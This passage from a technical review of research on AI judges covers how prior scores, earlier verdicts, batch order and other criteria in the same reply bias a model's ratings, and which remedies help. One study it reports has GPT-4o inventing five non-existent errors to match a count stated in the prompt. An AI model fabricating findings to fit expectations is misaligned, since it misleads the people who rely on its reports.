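| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
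| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, though for two of them the interval only just excludes zero. The last two changes in pass rate could be chance. Size doesn't predict the effect, since the smallest Llama model was clearly affected and the other two hardly at all. The pass rate also depends on how many scores lie near 4.0, so although Gemma's scores fell by much less than those of Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma failed more answers as a result.

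The effect was weakest for code review, where scores fell by only 0.05 on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three kinds of task. That is mildly reassuring for the team in the opening example, though it rests on only five pieces of code. Kapetanovic and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling the 20 tasks, so the intervals reflect the small sample. Judging one text a hundred times gives a precise average score for that text but no information about others.

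Answers that scored close to 5 under the plain prompt could be pushed down by any disturbance, but scores also fell where the plain average was lower. Kapetanovic and colleagues looked separately at the 60 combinations of judge and task with a plain average of at least 3.0 and below 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23.

The experiment doesn't show that the prior score alone caused the drop, because the prompt that included it also had an attempt number and a different layout. It also doesn't show whether a random 4.8 would have raised the scores, because every prior score was a failing one.

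The score also reached the judge as a line of text in a single prompt. In a real conversation, the judge would see its own earlier verdict in an assistant message, usually with its reasons, and the effect could be stronger or weaker. Huang and colleagues offer a hint from a two-turn test on estimation questions, in which the model first says whether the answer is higher or lower than some value and then gives its own estimate. GPT-4o showed clear anchoring on 37% of these questions, compared with 13% when an irrelevant number preceded the question. But the values in the two-turn test were about the quantity being estimated, and that alone could explain the difference.

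### Does the value of the score matter?

Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't tell the judges that the prior scores were random. A judge that took them as genuine could reasonably mark a text down a little, because a draft that failed badly last time may still have faults that are hard to spot. But then a prior score of 1.0 should lower the new score much more than a 3.9, which nearly passed.

To test this, they gave GPT-4.1 one creative-writing answer with prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. Its average score was 5.00 under the plain prompt, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with a prior score, so the revision note alone accounts for almost a third of the drop. They also recorded the probability of each possible first digit of the score. With any of the four prior scores, the probability of a 5 fell from 0.93 to practically zero and that of a 4 rose to practically one. They describe this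 as a threshold-like pattern, in which the presence of a prior score matters much more than its value.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Scores of 4.1 and 4.9 both begin with 4, and once the probability of a 4 has reached one, it can't rise further. The scores could therefore have followed the prior score quite closely without any change in these probabilities. Also, Kapetanovic and colleagues chose this text because it showed a strong effect. When they repeated the test on three Llama models, only the smallest showed a partly similar pattern, and the other two barely reacted to the prior score.

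Their test of remedies, on a summarization answer, suggests instead that the prior score's value matters more than its presence. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.267 for each additional point in the prior score. If the relation is linear, the judge would give about 3.4 after a prior score of 1.0 and about 4.2 after a 3.9, compared with 4.25 when shown no prior score. A prior score of 3.9, just below the pass mark, would therefore have almost no effect, and nearly all of the drop would depend on the prior score's value. Each result comes from one model and one text, so it is too early to say that a score's presence matters more than its value.

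Kapetanovic and colleagues note that separating the components would require a matched prompt with an irrelevant number. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) used a similar control for factual estimates in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They put a sentence about a slot machine before each of 100 questions, with either a number in it or a string of Xs of the same token length. Estimates from all four models, two Qwen and two Llama, moved down after low numbers and up after high ones. At least in these small models, then, the shift comes from the number itself rather than the extra sentence, and the number's value determines the direction.

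High and low numbers in the prompt also shifted the answers of newer and larger models. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages. Some prompts overstated the number of errors in a passage by two, and others understated it by two. The stated counts therefore differed by four, and the counts reported by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two older GPT and Claude models differed by 3.3 to 3.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro's counts differed by only 0.14, but it reported too few errors whatever the prompt stated.

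Yang's prompts specified how many errors to find, so some of this is probably instruction-following rather than anchoring. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no count. When the prompt gave the count as six, it listed the same error and five that didn't exist, including four imaginary spaces before punctuation marks. Still, a judge that has settled on a score because of an earlier one may be just as able to produce reasons for it, and a reader who checks only that reasons are given would not notice the earlier score's influence.

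### Wrong labels in a compliance system

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An earlier classifier, based on Llama 3 8B, had labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly.

GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the 222 errors when the prompt left out the old, wrong label and 11.3% when the prompt included it. The revision note alone made no real difference (23.0%). GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong label 66% of the time without seeing the old label and 82% of the time when it could see it. Shared errors were therefore the larger problem here, and showing the old label made the problem worse.

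For the other 219 messages, the researchers picked a wrong label at random and presented it as the earlier result. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these messages correctly, and it switched to the assigned wrong label on 17 of them (10.2%). Some verdicts might have changed in a second fresh run anyway, but the researchers didn't do one. The fall in accuracy is firmer evidence, with a 95% interval of 3.2 to 12.3 percentage points.

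These results don't prove that passing on the old labels would hurt the real system. In a fresh context, GPT-4.1 was right about 48 messages in the first group and 167 in the second, or 49% overall, which is no better than the old classifier. A label from an equally accurate source deserves weight. The experiment showed GPT-4.1 only wrong labels, but about half the labels in the real system would be right. Those might help with the 52 messages in the second group that GPT-4.1 misjudged by itself. Fixing 23 of them would make up for the 23 corrections lost in the first group.

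Accuracy would then be the same with or without the earlier label. But a company usually pays for a second check to catch mistakes in the first, and a judge that follows the earlier label catches fewer of them.

### Warnings and step-by-step analysis

The obvious remedy is to leave the earlier score out of the prompt. If that's inconvenient, a developer might tell the judge to ignore the score, or to analyze the answer carefully before scoring it. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried both instructions with GPT-4.1. One warned the judge to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. The other asked it to examine each criterion separately, using evidence from the answer, before scoring.

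The table gives the results for the summarization answer. The last column shows how much the new score rose for each additional point in the prior score.

| Prompt | Without prior score | With prior score | Change | Rise per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Step-by-step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Neither instruction reduced the drop. Step-by-step analysis made it almost 50% larger, but only because the fresh score went up; the score with a prior score visible was the same as under the ordinary prompt. More worryingly, the last column shows that GPT-4.1's verdict followed the random number about twice as closely when it reasoned before scoring. Perhaps the analysis gave the judge more room to look for faults that would explain a bad earlier score.

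With the warning, the judge stopped responding to the value of the prior score, as instructed, but it still scored the text nearly half a point lower than when the prompt contained no prior score. A developer who tested the warning only by comparing a prior score of 1 with a prior score of 3 would find no difference and might conclude that it had worked. To detect the drop, the developer would also need to test a prompt with no prior score.

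The warning worked better on the marketing messages. For messages with a randomly assigned wrong label, accuracy was 74.4% with and without the label, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Only 7 of 163 correct verdicts switched to the wrong label. The warning was less effective on the old classifier's errors, where GPT-4.1 corrected 22.5% when it saw the label and 29.7% when it didn't. Step-by-step analysis raised the correction rate on these errors to 36.9% in a fresh context, but showing the label brought it back down to 22.5%. On the other messages, the label still lowered accuracy by 5.5 points with step-by-step analysis, which is not clearly different from the 7.8-point loss with the ordinary prompt.

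A warning may work better for categories because the judge can discard a label entirely, while a score can drift by a few tenths without contradicting the judge's analysis. This is a guess, since the two tests also differ in subject and in the kind of error they measure. Guo and colleagues found a similar partial effect in their small models, where explicit warnings not to trust a quoted source reduced the influence of its answer but did not eliminate it.

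Models that reason by default can also be anchored. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, had its scores fall by 0.27 in the main experiment. In Huang and colleagues' tests of eleven models, two reasoning models were anchored on the smallest shares of estimation questions, 22% and 25%, compared with 27% for GPT-4o. The reasoning models were also among the largest, so reasoning may not explain their lower shares. When Huang and colleagues had two small models set a standard for the answer before giving it, the share of anchored answers fell from 35% to 25% for Llama 3.1 8B but stayed at about 40% for Qwen2.5 7B. Just asking the models to think carefully helped neither.

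Even if an earlier score contains useful information, it is safer to get the new score without showing the judge the earlier one, and combine the two afterwards. The developer can then decide how much weight to give the earlier score based on that rater's track record.

### Where the number acts inside the model

Huang and colleagues also looked for where in a model anchoring happens. They used causal tracing on Llama 3.1 8B. This method disrupts the model's processing of a prompt, then restores the internal state of one token at one layer to see how far the original answer returns. Restoring the anchor's tokens had an effect only in the first half of the model's 32 layers. They concluded that anchoring is shallow, meaning it acts early, before the model has worked out much of the prompt's meaning. They traced only ten questions, all chosen because the model was anchored on them.

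Owusu and colleagues found the same early concentration in Llama models, but in Qwen models the most important connections were in the middle and later layers. Within each model, about two thirds of the top-ranked connections were the same for low and high anchors. Kawada and Kellis, who studied suggested answers rather than irrelevant numbers, found that the suggestion passed into the model's answer about 80% of the way through the network in both Llama and Qwen.

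These findings are easier to reconcile if the number affects the answer in stages. The model first processes the number, and information about it then passes through later tokens towards the answer. After that, restoring the original token changes nothing, so a method that restores anchor tokens will tend to point to early layers even if the decision happens late. None of these studies examined a model's internals while it was scoring text against a rubric, so the mechanism in AI judges is still an open question.

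Asking the judge to check itself may not solve the problem. Kawada and Kellis found that models that had correctly rejected a suggested answer to a logic puzzle when asked to assess it still adopted that answer 93% to 100% of the time when solving the puzzle. A judge could likewise correctly state that an earlier score is irrelevant and then give a score that depends on it.

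## A run of earlier verdicts on other items

Kapetanovic and colleagues showed the judge an earlier score for the same text it was scoring, whereas the ten earlier verdicts in the code review are about other changes.

Suppose the eleventh change is borderline, and the judge approves it half the time in a fresh context. A researcher puts it at the end of two chats, one where the judge has just approved ten good changes and one where it has just rejected ten bad ones. Assimilation would move the new verdict towards the earlier ones, so the judge might approve the change 60% of the time after the approvals and 40% after the rejections. Contrast would move it away from them, so the judge might approve the change 40% of the time after the approvals and 60% after the rejections.

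Both approval rates could also shift in the same direction. If the judge approves the change 60% of the time after either history and less often in a fresh conversation, it shows neither assimilation nor contrast, but having any history has made it more lenient. An experiment therefore needs the fresh condition as well as the two histories. The difference between the approval rates after the two histories measures assimilation or contrast, and the difference between their average and the fresh rate measures the general shift.

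### Middling documents after good and bad ones

An early experiment of this kind comes from research on search engines, where assessors grade how relevant each document is to a query. In 2013, Scholer and colleagues found that people who started with less relevant documents gave higher grades to later ones. This effect is called threshold priming, because the first documents seem to set the standard for the rest.

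In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested four language models for the same effect. For each of ten queries, such as "how long is life cycle of flea", they picked four or eight passages that human assessors had graded 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. They put these after four or eight others that were either highly relevant (grade 3) or irrelevant (grade 0), and asked the model to grade the whole batch in one reply. They repeated this with 20 random draws per query.

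The models mostly showed contrast. In the shortest batches, GPT-4o graded the middling passages 1.08 on average after highly relevant passages and 1.67 after irrelevant ones. In the longest batches, the averages were 1.29 and 2.06. GPT-3.5 and the smaller LLaMa2 model also showed contrast. The larger LLaMa2 model did so only in the shortest batches, and in the longest it showed slight, barely significant assimilation (p = 0.049). The effect also depended on the query. For one about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, GPT-4o graded the middling passages higher after highly relevant ones in two of the three batch sizes.

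The experiment had no fresh condition, so we can't tell whether the good passages lowered the grades or the bad ones raised them. The good passages may also have provided useful information, since a judge that has just read four exact answers about the life cycle of a flea can better identify what a vague passage leaves out. And because the model read every passage before grading any, the contrast may come from the passages rather than from their grades.

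A partly overlapping team, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), tested whether personality prompts could reduce the effect. Psychologists have linked some traits, such as openness, to weaker cognitive biases in people, so the team told three models to imitate people who were high or low in each of the "Big Five" traits. For each of the ten personas, they counted in how many of eight set-ups the gap between the two histories was smaller than with no persona. Low neuroticism narrowed the gap in six of the eight for all three models. High agreeableness narrowed it in all eight for both Llama 3 models and in none for GPT-3.5.

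These counts are weak evidence. A persona with no effect would narrow the gap in about four of eight set-ups by chance, and in six or more about one time in seven if the set-ups were independent. For the smaller Llama model, high neuroticism narrowed the gap in eight set-ups and low neuroticism in six, so the trait may not matter. The team also didn't test accuracy, and a persona that graded every document 2 would close the gap completely.

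### Yes/no verdicts after 5 to 50 turns

Temkit's study is the largest with real chat histories. It uses three yes/no questions: whether a piece of code is production-ready, whether a comment is appropriate and whether a meal is a healthy choice. Temkit wrote 21 test items for each question, about a third clearly good, a third clearly bad and a third ambiguous.

Twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and the open-weight Llama and Qwen families judged each item in a fresh context and after histories of 5, 10, 20 and 50 turns. The verdicts in each history were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. These verdicts were accurate, so a history of mostly rejections also contained mostly bad items. Ten repetitions of every condition at temperature 1 brought the total to 84,088 calls.

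Temkit's bias score for an item is the change the history makes to the probability of a given answer. The average score was −0.054, or −0.17 standard deviations (d = −0.17), which is a small effect by the usual conventions. The judge's majority answer over ten repetitions with the history differed from its majority answer in the fresh context in 15.3% of 8,387 comparisons. This flip rate was 29.3% for code, 10.9% for comments and 6.4% for meals.

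The effect was larger where the judge was unsure. When its ten fresh answers split 7 to 3 or closer, d was −0.36, compared with −0.15 when all ten agreed. We should expect this even if a history lowers the log-odds equally on every item, because a drop of half a unit takes a probability of 50% to 38%, but 98% only to 97%. The models were often sure about items that Temkit had labelled ambiguous, giving the same fresh answer all ten times in 79% of those cases.

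### Which way the verdicts moved

Temkit concludes that histories push judges towards "no" and that a history of rejections has the strongest effect, but the study's numbers seem to contradict this.

The score is difficult to interpret because it measures the change in the probability of "no" after a mostly-"no" history, but of "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history. A negative score after a mostly-"no" history therefore means that the judge said "no" less often. The table converts all three averages into changes in "yes" answers.

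| History | Answer the score tracks | Average score | Change in "yes" answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 |
| Evenly split | "no" | −0.101 | +10.1 |
| 90% "yes" | "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 |

On this reading, every kind of history made the judges more lenient. Approvals rose more after rejections than after earlier approvals, which is a mild contrast effect. The headline score of −0.054 is the plain average of the three rows, so it mixes changes in "no" answers with changes in "yes" answers and has no clear direction. The average change in "yes" answers is +8.9 points.

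Several other results support this reading. Temkit measured how likely two small models, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, were to begin their reply with "yes" on the code items. In a fresh context the probability was 0.13 for one model and 0.14 for the other, and it rose after every history tested, whether mostly "no" or mostly "yes". Both models had average scores of about −0.39 on these items after 50 mostly-"no" turns. Those scores can't mean 39 percentage points more "no" answers, because "no" would have to rise from roughly 87% to well over 100%.

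An appendix also lists five comments, including an angry demand for a refund, that GPT-4.1 Nano labeled inappropriate ten times out of ten in a fresh context. After ten mostly negative turns, it labeled them appropriate all ten times. Their score is −1.00, which Temkit correctly explains there as a shift away from the history. These examples illustrate what a negative score means, but because they are the most extreme ones, they don't show how common such reversals are.

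The conflict appears throughout the write-up. One figure labels negative scores "conforming", while the section on assimilation and contrast defines positive scores as conforming. The summary of an earlier version, published with the code, reports "Assimilation, not contrast". The later version reports assimilation on items whose correct answer matches the history and contrast on the others. It adds that the judge merely stays near its original verdict on those other items, but then the average score would be about zero rather than −0.116. The label "contrarian" for Qwen3 4B, the one model with a clearly positive score, also conflicts with the definition of positive scores as conforming.

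The data format released with the code records each parsed answer with its condition, so counting the "yes" answers in each condition would settle the direction of the effect. Until someone publishes that count, the evidence better supports the reading that the judge answers "yes" more often after any history, though the printed formula may still contain an error. If that reading is right, ten rejections make an eleventh less likely, whereas the worry that motivated the study was that they would make it more likely.

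It is unclear why a history should make judges lenient. For the code items, it may be partly because the judges rejected nearly everything in a fresh context, so almost any change in their verdicts would be toward approval. The contrast effect is easier to explain, since ordinary code looks better after nine or more bad examples. But bad items and rejections always appeared together in the histories, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

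### Five turns or fifty

Longer histories had almost no additional effect on the verdicts. The correlation between the number of turns and the bias score was −0.001, and five turns shifted the verdicts about as much as fifty. Temkit didn't test one to four turns, so a single verdict might be enough to produce the full shift. But history length did affect the first-word probabilities in Llama 3.2 3B, where the probability of "yes" was another 4 points higher after 50 mostly-"no" turns than after 5, and another 13 points higher after 50 mostly-"yes" turns, while GPT-4.1 Nano's probabilities were similar after 5 and 50 turns.

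Temkit tested whether recent turns matter more by putting five "no" turns at the start of a 50-turn history, at the end, or throughout it. The other 45 turns were evenly split. The two small models' average scores on code were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38. Temkit concludes that five biased turns are enough wherever they appear.

However, 50 evenly split turns gave −0.30 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.45 for Llama 3.2 3B on the same items, an average of about −0.38. The five extra "no" turns therefore made no visible difference in any position, so the test can't show whether their position matters.

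In a more informative control, Temkit replaced the 50 evenly split judgments with 50 trivia questions and answers, such as the capital of France. For GPT-4.1 Nano, the score shrank from −0.30 to −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. For Llama 3.2 3B, it shrank from −0.45 to −0.18. Most of the shift therefore depends on the earlier turns being judgments, rather than on length alone. This control covers only two small models and 21 pieces of code, but its result fits the rest of the data, where the presence of earlier judgments mattered more than whether they were mostly "yes" or "no".

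### How much of the flip rate is noise

Some of the 15.3% would have flipped without any history, because two sets of fresh answers can also have different majorities. Temkit didn't run the fresh condition twice, but the published counts are enough to estimate how many.

In 88% of the comparisons with enough usable fresh answers, all ten, or nearly all, of the parseable repetitions gave the same answer, and a second fresh run would rarely change the majority. In another 6%, the minority answer appeared once or twice in ten, and the majority would flip at most about 4% of the time. In the last 6%, the split was 7 to 3 or closer, and the majority would flip between 18% and 50% of the time. Overall, two fresh runs should disagree on roughly 1% to 3% of items.

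This estimate leaves out 1,308 comparisons with fewer than five usable fresh answers, where noise could be much greater. But even if a quarter of those flipped by chance, noise would explain less than half of the 15.3%. The history therefore seems to have caused most of the flips.

The rate still doesn't apply to a working system. Temkit deliberately made about a third of the items ambiguous, and a system with mostly clear cases would have fewer flips. The dataset also has only 63 items, all written by one author. When five outside raters sorted them into good, bad and ambiguous, their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was only 0.28 for the code items, which had the most flips.

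About 7% of replies couldn't be parsed as "yes" or "no". Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 30B produced most of these, often by writing that the answer depends on something. The failures were more common in fresh contexts (9.7%) than after a history (6.3% to 7.4%), so they could distort the comparison. Temkit filled in the missing answers in the two most extreme ways, and d ranged from −0.03 to −0.32. An earlier version of the software also tended to classify hedged replies as "no", and correcting this moved 1,643 replies from "no" to "yes".

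### Sorted and interleaved lists

In the main experiment, Temkit wrote the histories. In a smaller one, three models judged all 21 items for each question in a single conversation, so their own answers became the history. Some runs presented the clearly good items first, then the ambiguous ones, then the clearly bad ones. Others alternated between items that deserved a "yes" and items that deserved a "no".

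In the sorted runs, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by position 14, where the clearly bad items began. A judge with no memory of earlier items would produce the same curve, because it would approve the good items, give mixed verdicts on the ambiguous ones and reject the bad ones. Temkit describes the rise as dramatic drift, in which the judge's own answers create an increasingly biased context, but an appendix to the study acknowledges that the sorting could also produce it.

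The interleaved runs showed no such trend, but they wouldn't have shown one even if the judge had no memory of earlier items, because good and bad items were mixed throughout the list. The relevant comparison is between each item's verdict in the list and its verdict in a fresh context. The average difference was −0.015 in the sorted runs, which is indistinguishable from zero, and −0.116 in the interleaved runs. Interleaving, which Temkit recommends as a remedy, was associated with the larger average difference. However, shifts in opposite directions at the two ends of the list could have cancelled out in the sorted runs' average.

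Running the sorted list in reverse would be a better test. If early verdicts influence later ones, the good items should get different verdicts after a long run of rejections than they got when they came first.

### Shuffled batches

Shuffling the same items many times lets researchers separate an item's quality from the effect of what came before it, because each item follows many different neighbours. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) gave 30 research proposals to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 200 random orders. For each order, the judge read all 30 proposals in one context and accepted or rejected them in turn.

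Gemini accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because each proposal appears only once per batch, so after a good one the other 29 are slightly weaker on average. This alone could produce a gap of up to 1/29, or 3.4 points, in a judge with no memory.

Li and Ding dealt with this by fitting a model that gives each proposal its own quality:

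log-odds of acceptance = quality of the proposal + β × (1 if the judge accepted the previous one, otherwise 0) + γ × (1 if the proposal comes first, otherwise 0) + leniency in this batch

β was negative for all three judges, which indicates contrast rather than the assimilation a positive β would indicate. For GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, verdicts further back also mattered, so the models fitted to them include the last three verdicts. β for the most recent verdict was −1.055 in the Claude Haiku 4.5 version that Li and Ding used in simulations. At that value, an acceptance just before would lower a proposal's chance of acceptance from 60% to 34%. On 100 new batches, 34 of 36 observed transition rates fell within the ranges the fitted models predicted.

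Every batch contained the same 30 proposals, so comparing them with each other, as a grant panel does, should give the same result in any order. The judges may instead have been avoiding streaks. Daniel Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) studied this habit in asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, who become less likely to repeat a decision they have just made. Streak avoidance and contrast between neighbouring proposals would both make β negative, and this experiment can't distinguish them.

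Random orders give each item a similar mix of neighbours only in the long run. A Williams design does this in a few batches, because every item appears once in each position and once directly after every other item. For four items, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB form such a design. In simulations with six items, Li and Ding found that a Williams design picked the best item 1 to 3 percentage points more often than random orders when the judge's verdicts depended strongly on position, and made no difference when they didn't. Balancing the orders spreads the influence of earlier verdicts evenly across the items, but individual verdicts still depend on the ones before them.

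### Earlier verdicts or earlier texts?

The studies so far leave open whether the judge reacts to its earlier verdicts or to the items it gave them to. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested the two separately. Five open-weight models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, judged items in batches of 25 and wrote all the verdicts in one reply. The researchers stopped the reply just before the verdict on a chosen item, then replaced either the earlier verdicts or the neighbouring texts. Replacing only the verdicts, with those from another batch, changed 7% to 23% of decisions on the chosen items. Replacing only the texts changed 9% to 26%.

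So the verdicts have their own influence, about as large as that of the texts. Some of it may come from mismatch, since verdicts from another batch often make no sense next to the texts they now accompany. When the researchers replaced both together, which restores the match, the changes were no larger (9% to 22%). When they inserted the verdicts that the model gives to the same neighbours in fresh contexts, only 2% to 12% of decisions changed.

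Xie and Alanwar also ran the noise controls that Temkit's study lacks. They had the models judge 2,000 social-media comments for harm and 2,000 short answers to science questions, then judge the same items again in new random batches. The table compares how many yes/no decisions changed with the new batches and how many changed after alterations that should make no difference.

| Change | Decisions that changed |
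|---|---|
| Same prompts, run singly instead of in parallel | 0.5% to 2.1% |
| Items renamed or instruction reworded, whichever changed more | 4.2% to 8.4% |
| New random batches | 11% to 22% |

In one case, a model marked a student's answer correct when judging it alone but only partly correct in two of three random batches, with high confidence each time. Larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions in new batches. The five smaller models changed only 3% to 4% when judging whether a restaurant or shop review was positive, which was easy for them. On the two harder tasks, models still changed 6% to 21% of the decisions they had been sure about in a fresh context, compared with 14% to 38% of the others.

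Most of the variation between batches came from the order of the other items, and a smaller part from the item's own position. The choice of other items accounted for only 11% to 22%. But a random batch of 25 usually contains a fair mix of good and bad items, so we can't infer the effect of ten bad ones in a row from these results.

A developer who checked only the judge's accuracy would probably miss this. Xie and Alanwar measured how reliably the judge ranked a truly positive item above a truly negative one, and batching changed this figure by between −0.033 and +0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. The verdicts that changed from wrong to right nearly cancelled out those that changed from right to wrong.

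Shuffling and voting removed only part of the variation. Running each batch in nine different orders and taking the majority verdict left 52% to 60% of the flips between batches. When each item was judged in fifteen different random batches, the majority verdict still differed from the fresh verdict on 8.4% to 17.8% of items. Smaller batches weren't much safer. Even with five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from fresh ones.

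When the fifteen-batch majority and the fresh verdict disagreed, the majority matched the human label more often than the fresh verdict did in four of the ten combinations of model and task. Earlier items may help a judge apply the scale more accurately, much as reading a few essays might help a teacher grade the next one.

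## Several criteria judged in one reply

A fresh context for every essay keeps out verdicts on other essays, but not the scores the judge has already written for other criteria in the same reply. Suppose it scores grammar and then argument, each from 1 to 5. Once it has written a 2 for grammar, it draws the argument score from

P(argument score | rubric, essay, grammar score = 2)

In a separate call, the judge would draw the argument score from P(argument score | rubric, essay). The judge can read the argument directly, so the grammar score adds no evidence about it, and any shift that score causes is context contamination. Contamination can also spread chance errors from one score to another. On another run, the judge might have given the same essay a 3 for grammar, and an argument score influenced by it would then have risen too.

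This is the halo effect, which Thorndike (1920) described in human ratings. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) gives the common definition, "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes", and a broader one from Cooper (1981), which covers any correlation between ratings of two independent attributes. An AI judge could produce a halo effect if one score influenced the next, or if an overall impression of the essay influenced all the scores. Judging each criterion in a separate call prevents only the first, because the judge still reads the whole essay each time and may form the same overall impression.

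### Good essays are often good in several ways

People who write grammatically often argue well too, so a judge's grammar and argument scores should correlate even without a halo effect. The table shows two classes of four essays, with a different judge for each class. Both judges score grammar correctly. The careful judge also scores argument correctly, while the halo judge gives each essay an argument score halfway between the correct one and its grammar score.

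| Judge | Grammar scores | Right argument scores | Judge's argument scores | Correlation between the judge's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful judge | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2, 1, 5, 4 | 2, 1, 5, 4 | 0.80 |
| Halo judge | 1, 1, 5, 5 | 1, 5, 1, 5 | 1, 3, 3, 5 | 0.71 |

The careful judge's scores have the higher correlation because grammar and argument are related in the class it scored. They are unrelated in the halo judge's class, so that judge's errors produce the whole correlation of 0.71. Only the scoring errors distinguish the two cases. The halo judge scores the argument two points too low in the essay with poor grammar and a good argument, and two points too high in the essay with good grammar and a poor argument.

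Real data have the same problem. In Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian student essays, the average raw correlation between criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 for the AI judges and was 0.64 for the human marks. We can't tell from those figures whether the AI judges or the human markers have the stronger halo effect, or whether either group has one.

### Evidence from summaries and stories

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 score news summaries from 1 to 10 on coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance, all in one output. GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. They concluded that the earlier score anchors the later one.

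The gap overstates the case for contamination. The experts rated most summaries 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and when scores hardly vary, small disagreements are enough to weaken any correlation. GPT-4 may also treat coherence and consistency as nearly the same quality, in which case its scores would correlate just as strongly if it judged each in a separate call. Stureborg and colleagues don't report a comparison with separate calls. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* gives some reason to suspect that GPT-4 confuses the two. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) altered texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular aspect of quality, and found that models confuse criteria.

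A second experiment by Stureborg and colleagues is more informative, though its effect is much smaller. They had GPT-3.5 score the same four qualities but varied the position of coherence in the output. The rank correlation between its coherence scores and the experts' was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 second, 0.359 third and 0.368 last. This fits the idea that earlier scores interfere with later ones, but the differences are small and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

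*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* extends this to six newer open-weight judges, which scored stories on six criteria and summaries on four. The researchers rotated the criteria so that each appeared equally often in every position, and the order significantly changed the scores. Order should not affect the scores, so this is better evidence of contamination than a high correlation. But rotating the criteria also changes their order in the prompt, so the cause could be the prompt's list rather than the scores already written. A cleaner test would stop the reply after the first score, replace that score and see whether the next one changes, as Xie and Alanwar did with verdicts on neighbouring items.

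Asking for an overall verdict in the same reply makes cause and effect even harder to separate. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), judges gave an overall preference between answers and a preference on each of completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. The style score correlated perfectly with the overall score. The paper interprets this as judges giving style too much weight, but a halo effect, where a judge that likes an answer overall also praises its style, could produce the same correlation.

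### Twelve essay judges compared with human raters

Sunkavalli's audit, from August 2026, tries to separate the halo effect from real correlation by first removing what a statistical model can predict. The twelve judges gave each essay all five of its scores in one reply. Sunkavalli then fitted a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for studying human examiners, which predicts each score from

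log(P(score k) / P(next lower score)) = essay quality − judge's severity − criterion's difficulty − repetition effect − threshold for k

A residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. If a judge scores an essay higher than predicted on both grammar and argument, both residuals are positive. Sunkavalli's measure of halo is the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different criteria.

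The mean over the twelve judges was 0.264, and the values ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. A school that chose a judge by its agreement with human marks wouldn't notice this difference, because Sonnet 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite correlated with those marks almost equally (0.51 and 0.50).

Halo also makes a total score less reliable than the number of criteria suggests. If the residuals were pure error, the formula for the effective number of verdicts would apply to them, and five criteria would average out errors only as well as 2.4 independent scores at the mean correlation, or 1.7 at Nova 2 Lite's. The residuals probably aren't pure error, though, because a judge that is the only one to notice that an essay misses the topic may be right to lower several scores at once.

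Whether AI judges have a stronger halo effect than trained people depends on how they are compared. Sunkavalli first compared the AI judges with human raters of two sets of English essays. The raters of one set had almost no residual halo, and those of the other had about as much as the average AI judge. But the AI judges had scored different essays, in another language and under another rubric. Sunkavalli therefore had them score the English essays on the human raters' criteria, and fitted one model to all the scores for each set.

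| Comparison | Residual halo of AI judges | Residual halo of human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian essays for AI judges, English essays for people | 0.15 to 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.07 in one set, 0.26 in the other |
| Same English essays, set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same English essays, set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

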